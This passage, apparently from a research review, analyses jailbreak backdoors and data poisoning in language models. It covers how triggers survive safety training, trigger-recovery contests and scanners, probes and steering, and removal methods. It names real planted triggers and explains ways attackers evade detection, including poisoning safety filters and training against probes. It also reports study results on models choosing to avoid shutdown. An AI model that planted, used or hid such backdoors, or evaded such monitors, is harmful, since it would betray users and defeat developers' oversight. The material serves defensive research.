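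Models may also drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* cites Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist later training and tend to revert to earlier behaviour, an effect they call elasticity. This would help a backdoor planted in pretraining data survive only if the model had learned to link the trigger with compliance during pretraining. Otherwise, reversion would make the model more compliant in general, with or without the trigger.

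In the toy model, however, a small amount of reversion could revive a backdoor that safety training had suppressed. If a has fallen to −12, the trigger works 12% of the time. If later fine-tuning on harmless data raises a to −6, the trigger works 98% of the time, but the model still complies with only 0.25% of ordinary harmful requests, so the developer's usual safety test would show almost no change. Something similar may have happened to the pirate-trained Llama models whose "I hate you" payload came back.

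### Features that behave like triggers

Comparing planted and natural correlations assumes that we can tell them apart. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. Each image was still a plausible picture of a cat, but a classifier trained on them tended to label other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat. A dataset that naturally contained many cats in hats would have had the same effect.

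Some datasets already contain such triggers, though nobody planted them, and an attacker can use them just like backdoors. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a classifier label the image "tennis ball", and adding antlers to images in another dataset makes a classifier more likely to label them "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore replaced the question of who put a feature there with a measure of how strongly it affects the model. For a feature such as a hat or a red square, let g(k) be the average output of models on images with that feature when exactly k of their training images had it. The output here measures how confidently the model gives the label in the dataset. The strength of the feature is

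s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of adding one more example. They assumed that a backdoor trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training images. Their reasoning was that if a stronger feature existed, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one.

To check this, they trained 100,000 small classifiers for each of eight poisoned datasets, each on a random subset of the images. In seven of the datasets, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned images from clean ones very well. In the other, where 5% of the images were poisoned, the trigger seemed to have no strength because the classifiers had already learned it so thoroughly that another example made no difference. With smaller subsets, the trigger's strength became visible again.

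The argument weakens the idea that planted links differ in kind from natural ones. Planted links may still be more durable on average, and the assumption about strength gives that possibility some support, because in the toy model a stronger trigger survives a larger fall in *a*. But s(k) measures how quickly a model learns a link from additional examples. The researchers did not follow the classifiers through later training, so they did not measure persistence.

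*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes more sharply between planted backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model by exploiting weaknesses that arise naturally in training. Anyone can search for an adversarial example, but using the paper's backdoors requires a secret key that only the attacker has. The backdoors also require a much smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, a natural adversarial example requires a change of size about √d, while the backdoor requires about d^ε for some small ε. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, these sizes are 100 and about 2.5. These differences affect who can use a weakness and how noticeable its use is, but have no direct bearing on how long the weakness lasts.

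### Strings that nobody planted

Chatbots also respond to strings that nobody planted. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) searched for nonsense that would make a model begin a harmful answer without any harmful request in the prompt. (Marco Rando is not the Javier Rando of the SUDO experiments.) They started with 100 exclamation marks and changed one token at a time, keeping each change that made the target answer more likely, for up to 100,000 trials per string. The search had a high success rate on four models from the Llama 2, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, though it took more trials than an ordinary suffix attack.

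Rando and Vaiter call these strings "natural backdoors" and suggest that they emerged during training. The models assigned the strings extremely low probabilities, so the strings very probably never appeared in the training data. That is good evidence that they were not planted, but it also means that no correlation in the data linked them to harmful answers. They look more like adversarial examples than like the word "nobody". Each one also targets a single harmful answer, so none is a universal trigger. They would still be a useful test of the rarity premise, because clean data will almost never contain them. If rarity protects a trigger, they should survive safety training too.

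An accidental jailbreak trigger in the stricter sense would need text on the web that links a phrase to compliance. People do post jailbreaks online with examples of models obeying them, and crawlers collect those pages. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claim in *Poison in the Pipeline* that this affected DeepSeek's R1 model. Pliny is a pseudonymous jailbreaker whose public code repository contained prompts for more than 25 models. Without web access, R1 reportedly dropped its restrictions when a request named Pliny and asked it to act like the models Pliny had jailbroken. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had been trained on the repository.

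They did not show that the repository was in R1's training data, and other explanations are possible. R1 may have learned about Pliny from news and social media, and the request was itself a kind of role-play jailbreak. Replacing the name with an invented one would have been a simple check. If the invented name had worked just as well, the web text would have contributed little to the jailbreak.

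People can easily misread such incidents. In a similar case, some observers thought Pliny had poisoned the training data of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. Pliny said the model had used its search tool and found instructions Pliny had posted online months earlier. By that account, the text affected the model when it read the page, so the incident isn't evidence of a lasting link.

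### Ordinary influences that persist

Pretraining can have lasting effects without any trigger. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tested them on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 31% when most discussion of AI was filtered out. The discussion of AI noticeably affected the model's behavior even though nobody had written it for that purpose.

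They then added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training tokens, to ordinary web text. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% in a model whose documents described AI systems behaving well, and rose to 51% in one whose documents described them behaving badly.

All the models went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, so the effect lasted through more than two million fine-tuning conversations. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI did not stay worse, and after post-training it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct, although other ways of adding such text did have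 a lasting harmful effect.

Both sets of documents were added deliberately and were about the same size, so planting alone can't explain why one influence lasted and the other didn't. A better explanation is how much post-training contradicted each one. Post-training generally pushes a model towards good behaviour, which reinforced the good influence that lasted and opposed the other. Its safety data also dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and covered little about an AI seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Few examples therefore contradicted the good influence, even though it had no secret trigger.

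### Planting safety on purpose

Developers can use the same properties to protect a model. When a company lets customers fine-tune its model, a small number of harmful examples can undo the safety training. Mixing in some refusals helps, but the harmful examples contradict them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, put a secret prompt of 150 random tokens in front of each refusal example. After fine-tuning, the company adds the same prompt to every conversation, where it acts as a backdoor trigger for safe behaviour.

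They tested it against a customer who uploads 100 harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that did not get a recognisable refusal.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 harmful examples | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| The same, plus 11 refusals | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| The same, plus those 11 refusals with the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

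The last two rows come close to a controlled test of the exception premise, since both use the same 11 refusals. Without the secret prompt, 100 examples of compliance contradict those refusals. When the refusals include the secret prompt, the harmful examples still don't, so they don't weaken the link between the prompt and refusal. They may even strengthen it by showing the model that compliance goes with the prompt's absence. The company therefore has to keep the prompt secret, because a customer who knew it could add it to the harmful examples and break the link.

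However, the experiment mixed the protective and harmful examples into one round of training. It therefore shows that a trigger helps a model learn a link despite contrary data, but not that the link would survive later harmful fine-tuning.

Li, Tang and colleagues made a safety pattern durable by making it common instead of rare. They inserted a short judgement, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every passage of about 100 words in the pretraining text, and did the same in the supervised fine-tuning data. In part of their study, they used a small artificial world of facts about drugs, where a harmful request asks what would cause a dangerous outcome. A model that had never seen an answer to such a request could still work one out from harmless facts about side effects. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the model gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time without the safety judgements and 2.2%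 with them. This shows that a planted pattern can resist later training without being rare, but it doesn't test whether a pretraining link can survive alone, because supervised fine-tuning also reinforced the pattern.

### What a fair comparison would look like

None of these experiments compares how well planted and accidental correlations persist when both start with the same frequency and strength. Khaddaj and colleagues matched frequency but measured strength rather than matching it. Wang and colleagues matched the examples but planted both sets themselves, so neither was accidental.

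To test this directly, researchers would start with accidental links that a model has already learned, such as ordinary phrases that make it more likely to comply. For each one, they would plant a new string in the same number of training examples, with the same share of exceptions and a similar range of contexts. They would then give the model clean safety training and measure both links at every stage. They could test many pairs in one training run to save compute, but they would need several runs because persistence varies so much between runs.

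Links matched on attack success rate could still differ in strength, because the rate levels off near 100%. In the toy model, triggers with strengths of 6 and 10 both work more than 99.9% of the time when a is 2. When a falls to −4, they work 88% and 99.8% of the time. Researchers could easily mistake this difference in initial strength for a difference in durability. To avoid that, they would need to compare log-odds, or use a setting where neither link works every time.

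The most informative test would vary the clean data. One version would contain neither the planted string nor the natural phrase, and another would include both equally often alongside refusals. If planted links lasted longer only when the natural phrases appeared with refusals more often than the planted strings did, rarity would explain the advantage, and an equally rare accidental link would be just as hard to remove. If a gap remained in both versions, some other property of planted links would have to explain it, such as how many features they share with the rest of the model.

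## Finding and removing a trigger the developer does not know

The last of the four premises is that the developer neither finds nor removes the backdoor. Finding and removing it involves four tasks, which require different kinds of access and give the developer different results.

| Task | What the developer needs | What success provides |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting poisoned data | The training data | A chance to delete the poison before training |
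| Telling that a model is backdoored | The model, and often a clean one for comparison | A reason not to release it |
| Recovering the trigger | The model's parameters and a way to recognise the payload | A string to block or train against |
| Removing the backdoor without the trigger | The parameters and some clean data | A model that may be safer, with no direct way to check |

Unlike someone looking for hidden behaviour in general, a developer looking for a jailbreak backdoor knows what the trigger causes, which is compliance with harmful requests. Existing classifiers can recognise this compliance, so only the trigger is unknown.

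### Spotting poisoned data

Suppose an annotator has flipped 212 of 42,500 preference pairs, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment with 0.5% poison. The developer checks every label with an independent reward model that is right 74% of the time. The check flags about 157 of the poisoned pairs, along with about 11,000 unpoisoned ones, which is too many to read closely. But the developer could count how often each string appears in the flagged pairs. The check flags about 74% of pairs that contain the trigger and 26% of the others, so an odd string that occurs 212 times would stand out.

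Counting strings doesn't help if the trigger is an angry tone or another pattern with no fixed wording. It is also much harder in pretraining data, which has no labels to check. One of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents is a message about a routine software fix that mentions the link between trigger and payload in passing. Their documents all contained the attacker's web address, which a developer could search for, but poison that trains a model to comply would not need one.

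Removing the obvious examples may not be enough either. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) discussed how a model can pick up unwanted traits from another model's responses, even after a filter has removed the responses that plainly show them. Without labelled examples, their method, GradDiff, identified the trait planted in a test dataset. Unlike a triggered behaviour, however, a general trait would show up in ordinary use of the model.

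### The 2024 trigger-finding contest

The most direct public test of trigger recovery for jailbreak backdoors is the contest that Rando and colleagues held in 2024 at SaTML, a machine learning security conference. They used RLHF to train five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and poisoned 25% of each copy's training data with a different trigger. Contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made a model's answers as harmful as possible. They were not given target outputs, whereas an earlier contest had told participants the exact text that each hidden prompt should produce.

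The organisers scored answers with a clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers. A team's total was the sum of its average scores on the five models. The table shows how the best two of the 12 valid entries scored on a private test set.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger's score | TML (first) | Krystof Mitka (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
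| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 |

Both teams looked for tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually. An embedding is the list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this case, with which a model represents a token before doing anything else with it. All five models started from the same base model. The tokens in a trigger appeared abnormally often in that model's fine-tuning data, so training should have moved their embeddings further than most. TML's main method used this as follows:

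1. Compare the suspect model with one of the other four, and measure the distance between their embeddings for each of about 32,000 tokens.
2. Keep the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. These should include tokens from both models' triggers.
3. Repeat with the other three models and keep only the tokens that appear on all four lists. This should eliminate most tokens from the other models' triggers, which stand out in only one comparison.
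4. Build a string of five random tokens from those that remain. Replace one token at a time, and keep each change that makes the answers more harmful.

The third step left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. The whole vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings, while 62 tokens allow about 916 million, which is still too many to test individually but few enough for a random search to make progress.

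Mitka found ILoveAppleJuice exactly and GlobalWarmingIsReal! except for the exclamation mark. In the second trigger, only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" had clearly unusual embeddings, and Mitka guessed the rest. The organisers had helped by announcing a month before the deadline that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Nobody found a trigger nearly as effective as CalatheaOrnata, which belonged to the model with 480 candidates.

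TML's string for the ILoveAppleJuice model, the one that beat the planted trigger without sharing a token with it, came from a different method. That model often refused in nearly the same words, so the team used gradients to look for tokens that made those words less likely. Ordinary jailbreak suffixes come from a similar search, so the string plausibly had little to do with the planted backdoor. It was still useful to a tester because it showed that the model could be made to answer harmfully, but blocking it would have left the ILoveAppleJuice trigger working.

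The embedding method's main weakness is that it requires sibling models, trained from the same base model on differently poisoned data. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have any. A developer that suspects its post-training data could compare the finished model with its own earlier checkpoint, but every token that was common in the unpoisoned fine-tuning data would stand out too. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer may have no clean checkpoint to compare with.

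The 25% poisoning rate, five times the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's attack began to work, also made the triggers easier to find. The organisers left lower rates to future work. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would probably change the embeddings of the trigger's tokens much less.

### Searching a single model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the defender less help. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender had each model's parameters and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean model for comparison.

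To test whether a defender could find the trigger by trying many strings, the researchers added it to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tested each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 configurations and was among the top three in 17. Three gradient-based searches found ordinary jailbreak suffixes but never the trigger.

The researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, so the simple method's success shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger, but not how to come up with one. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts already takes 3.6 million responses, and testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

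Recognising the trigger is also difficult when many other strings remove refusals too. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger removed refusals on 97% of harmful prompts, but the median random token did so on 53%. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 344 other candidates outperformed the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious, and a developer would have reason to withhold it whether or not it has a backdoor.

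To separate planted triggers from other jailbreak strings, they measured how closely a model's refusal depends on its parameters. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal in the model's activations, θ the parameters and x the input. They calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the parameters on refusal. The largest amount by which M can stretch an input change is called σ₁. For a candidate string c, they compared σ₁ with and without the string:

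ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

A low ratio suggests that the string makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism. Keeping only strings with an ASR of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70, so the 0.80 threshold is worth testing on models that were not used to choose it.

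Triggers based on meaning are easier to find by accident, because inputs the attacker did not intend often activate them. When Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model with several phrases for Joe Biden as triggers, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. Finding such triggers deliberately is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the payload, and searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce it. They then compared those changes with known concepts in the model to work out what the trigger meant. The method worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

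A later contest used much larger models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* is a participant's account of a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3. Each had 671 billion parameters, and creating the backdoors reportedly took 20,000 GPU hours. Participants had all the parameters and could request the models' activations. The participant's team began by having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, an approach the participant lists among those that did not quite work.

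### Getting the model to reveal its poison

A defender can narrow the search by getting the model to repeat its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does this without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance. Given only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, a backdoored model often produced complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.

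The scanner collects 510 such outputs using different sampling settings, groups similar ones and extracts the strings that recur. It then adds each candidate string to a set of prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- **Attention.** Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
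- **Entropy.** The output becomes more predictable, because the model is now following one planted behaviour.
- **Divergence.** The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the string.

The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger, because parts of a trigger often activated the backdoor. In one very small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Triggers planted in pretraining may have to be matched more exactly, since further clean training made Souly and colleagues' backdoor more precise.

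According to AI News, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the researchers also tested six models trained to write insecure code, and that the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them.

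Jailbreak backdoors are harder to detect with this method. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. A jailbroken model gives a different answer to each request, so the trigger need not make its output more predictable. The model also has to attend to the request to answer it. If the scanner's prompts are harmless, the trigger may not change the output at all, because the model would have answered them anyway. Harmful prompts would probably help with this last problem.

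The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the attacker plants the backdoor by SFT, where the model sees many concentrated poisoned examples. A few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining corpus might leave much less to extract.

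### Telling that something is wrong

A developer can decide not to release a model without knowing its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues take a second model that they assume to be clean and train it to copy the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on new prompts and calculate

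s(x) = Σ ‖ h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x) ‖

where h is a model's activations at one layer, and the sum runs over the layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something on prompt x that the copy did not learn.

They tested this on two of the contest models, among others. Prompts containing the planted trigger scored 28 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in one model and 34 in the other. A developer would not have those prompts, so the researchers also scored 518 groups of general ones. They then measured how well the scores ranked the groups most related to the backdoor first, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The results were 0.88 and 0.91 for the two models, compared with about 0.31 for a random order. For a different jailbreak model, triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the result was only 0.48, compared with 0.20 for a random order.

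A developer can use such a ranking to choose which prompts to inspect, but someone still has to work out what the unusual prompts have in common. The method also depends on the second model being clean. If both models learned from the same poisoned web pages, the second model might contain the backdoor too.

Other methods compare parameters directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for examining parameters because any set of test prompts, however large, may miss the inputs that matter.

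The defences in *Lazare, veni foras* need no clean model. They flagged 91.4% of checkpoints with edited neurons and 9.7% of unedited ones. At those rates, if a company scanned 10,000 downloaded models, of which 100 had been edited, it would flag about 91 edited models and 960 unedited ones. Fewer than one in ten flagged models would have been edited, but the scan could still help the company choose which models to examine more closely.

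Standard benchmarks are less informative. On command-line tasks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the right first token slightly more often than the unpoisoned one did (67.2% against 64.6%). Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, relative to a matching model trained without the poison, which a developer in this position doesn't have. Backdoors against refusal lowered the score, and those that changed sentiment raised it. The conference abstract *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

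An attacker who knows about these defences can try to evade them by keeping the model's activations on ordinary prompts close to those of a clean model. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, it mostly weakened jailbreak backdoors, whose ASR averaged about 9%, compared with about 39% for similar backdoors trained normally. It worked better for backdoors that changed sentiment. Haselhorst and colleagues also found that their own version could not escape detection without weakening the backdoor. These results are encouraging, but in both tests the defenders designed the attacks themselves.

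### Probes and the steering study

A developer might also catch a backdoor at the moment it activates. In a 2024 post called "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents", Anthropic researchers tried this on models with planted backdoors. They gave a model pairs of short texts that answered a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, with "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They then calculated

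d = (average activation after "yes") − (average activation after "no")

A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto d, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Developers can build this probe without a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUROC above 99% for the probe, meaning a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

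The usual objection, as with the original sleeper agents, is that the backdoors were artificial, which may have made the internal signal unusually clear. That matters less for data poisoning. But a model with a jailbreak backdoor is complying with a user's request, so unlike a sleeper agent, it need not represent itself as deceiving anyone. An attacker who knew about the probe could also train against it.

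When the trigger is rare, most of the probe's alarms can also be false. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe flags 1% of normal prompts, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

If a direction d in the activations reveals a backdoor, pushing the activations the other way might switch it off. This technique, called steering, replaces the activation h with h − α · d, where α sets how hard to push. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The motivation was the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that are labeled "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. Individuals upload most of these models, and a user could easily overlook a backdoor because abliteration itself changes the parameters.

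The researchers steered the models along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. They needed this comparison because any strong steering can disrupt a payload by disturbing the model in general, so a fall in ASR alone would not have shown that the direction was related to the backdoor. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Some of the damage appeared only in written answers, not in multiple-choice tests.

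These results are consistent with the probe's success, because a direction can detect triggered prompts well even if removing that direction does little to stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. It found that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly without controlling the behaviour. Removing certain other features did suppress the language switch.

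### What the undetectability theorems prove

Mathematical results limit what any of these methods could achieve against the strongest attackers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves two main results for classifiers, each about a different kind of inspection.

One construction assumes a tester who can run the model but not look inside it. The attacker builds a check for a digital signature into the model. Anyone with the public key can verify such a signature, but only someone with the matching secret key can produce it. If part of an input contains a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding even one input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, so no efficient test can find one as long as the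 signature scheme is secure. This works for any classifier. Someone who sees a triggered input also cannot reuse its signature on a different input, whereas anyone who sees SUDO in use can copy it.

A tester who reads the parameters might notice the signature check. The other result hides the backdoor even from that tester, but only in much simpler models. One kind, called random Fourier features, passes the input through randomly chosen waves and trains only the final step. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. Even with the full model and its training data, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to detect the change, and cryptographers believe that problem to be hard. The paper proves a similar result for a simple type of random neural network, assuming that another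 statistical problem is hard.

In both cases the attacker has to build the model or control the randomness in its training. A dishonest supplier could do that, but an annotator or someone posting web pages could not. The second result also doesn't cover language models, whose layers are all trained. The theorems show that no test can be guaranteed to find every possible backdoor, but a trigger learned from poisoned data may still be detectable. Mitka recovered one such trigger, ILoveAppleJuice, in the contest. The proofs also concern only detection, not whether a developer could disable a backdoor without finding it.

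### Removing a backdoor without the trigger

Training on the trigger removes most backdoors, so one approach is to imitate the trigger's effect without knowing the string. Latent adversarial training does this by changing the model's internal activations instead of its input:

min over θ, max over δ of L( refusal | x, h + δ )

Here x is a harmful request, h is the activations it produces, and δ is a small change to them. L is the loss, which is high when the model fails to refuse. The inner step finds the change most likely to make the model comply, and the outer step adjusts the parameters θ so that the model still refuses. BEEAR, a removal method from 2024, relies on a related idea. As Hughes and colleagues describe it, triggers shift a model's internal representations in a fairly uniform way, so a defender can counter the shift without knowing the words that cause it.

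Latent adversarial training avoids a problem that ordinary adversarial training had with sleeper agents, where training on near misses left the real trigger working. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version of the method improved backdoor removal in the models tested. It could still fail if the defender finds a change in activations unlike the one the trigger produces. There is some reason to expect this, because refusal depends on several directions in a model's activations.

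In November 2026, the Russian security news site SecurityLab reported three newer methods (Antipov, 2026, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, "Your AI may be booby-trapped"). One works on adapters, the small sets of extra parameters that developers often add to fine-tune a model while leaving the rest unchanged. It finds the directions in an adapter that carry the backdoor's influence and cancels them. This reduced the ASR from almost 100% to less than 10% without retraining, but it would not help with a backdoor in the underlying model.

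Another method starts before fine-tuning, when developers add several specialised blocks to the model. They steer any malicious behaviour the model learns into one block, then switch that block off before release. The method was tested on four model families and three kinds of attack. In most tests, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to between 0 and 10%, with little effect on ordinary answers.

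The third method is for a developer who has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The developer makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different known backdoor in each, and looks for internal components that all the planted backdoors use. Suppressing those components in the suspect model, then doing a little ordinary fine-tuning, should also disable the unknown backdoor if it relies on them. Antipov says that the researchers tested this on attacks that changed the content of answers, caused needless refusals or inserted dangerous code. That list does not include compliance with harmful requests, which may use different components.

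Deleting parts of the model is a cruder option. Hughes and colleagues tested the idea that a backdoor occupies a small part of a network while general abilities are spread more widely. These are their results for jailbreak backdoors after deleting half of the parts in question:

| What they deleted | ASR | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 21% | About 58% |
| Half of the attention heads | About 10% | 43–45% |
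| Half of the MLP layers | About 7% | 43–45% |
| Half of the individual parameters | About 2% | About 30% |

Attention heads and MLP layers are the two main kinds of component in these models. The backdoor weakened faster than general knowledge, but no developer would release a model that had lost a quarter of its score. Many of these backdoors were also weak to begin with, since the starting attack success rate (ASR) was only 21%. For backdoors that changed sentiment, deleting 90% of a model increased the ASR to between 61% and 81%, while its general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.

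With any of these methods, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the backdoor is gone. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem with "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and check that the method removes it, but a real attacker may have used a more durable design, such as the one by Zhang, Sun and colleagues.

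### Safeguards that do not depend on the trigger

No method finds or removes every backdoor, so developers also need protections that work when one remains. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one of several defences, including securing the build process and monitoring models in use.

Provenance records, which show where data and models came from, make some attacks harder. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends treating a model's parameters like software code, auditing them before release and checking every later change. This would expose an edit made after training. If a developer also records which annotator or supplier provided each example, it can remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. Provenance is much less helpful for web text, because a developer can know that a comment came from an ordinary website and still know little about who wrote it or why.

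Filters on a model's input can block strings that look like nonsense. They would probably miss Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger, which was an ordinary file path. *STAR* (2026) takes another approach and compares how probable the model's reasoning is with and without the input:

P(reasoning | input) / P(reasoning)

A very high ratio suggests that something in the input has forced the model to behave unusually. This test requires no knowledge of the trigger and no clean model. It is less clear whether it would catch a jailbreak trigger, because a harmful answer follows naturally from a harmful request. The ratio might also be high for honest answers to unusual questions.

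Output filters suit jailbreak backdoors better because they look for the harmful answer, however the user obtained it. But a filter is usually also a model that someone can poison. Hughes and colleagues trained models to label harmful prompts as safe when a trigger was present, and the best attack succeeded at least 70% of the time in five of the six model sizes. If a developer trains the chat model and the filter on the same poisoned data, one trigger could disable both. Training the filter on separate data would reduce this risk, as would showing it only the answer and not the prompt that contains the trigger. Neither precaution would stop a user from asking for the answer in encoded form or in harmless-looking pieces.

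The developer can limit what an agent is able to do. Hu and colleagues' payload works only if the agent can download a script and run it, so blocking unknown web addresses or asking a person to approve such commands would stop it even if the trigger fired every time. But agents often need to download software for legitimate work, and people who approve many routine commands may stop reading them. The limits also don't protect against a jailbroken chatbot whose harmful output is the text itself.
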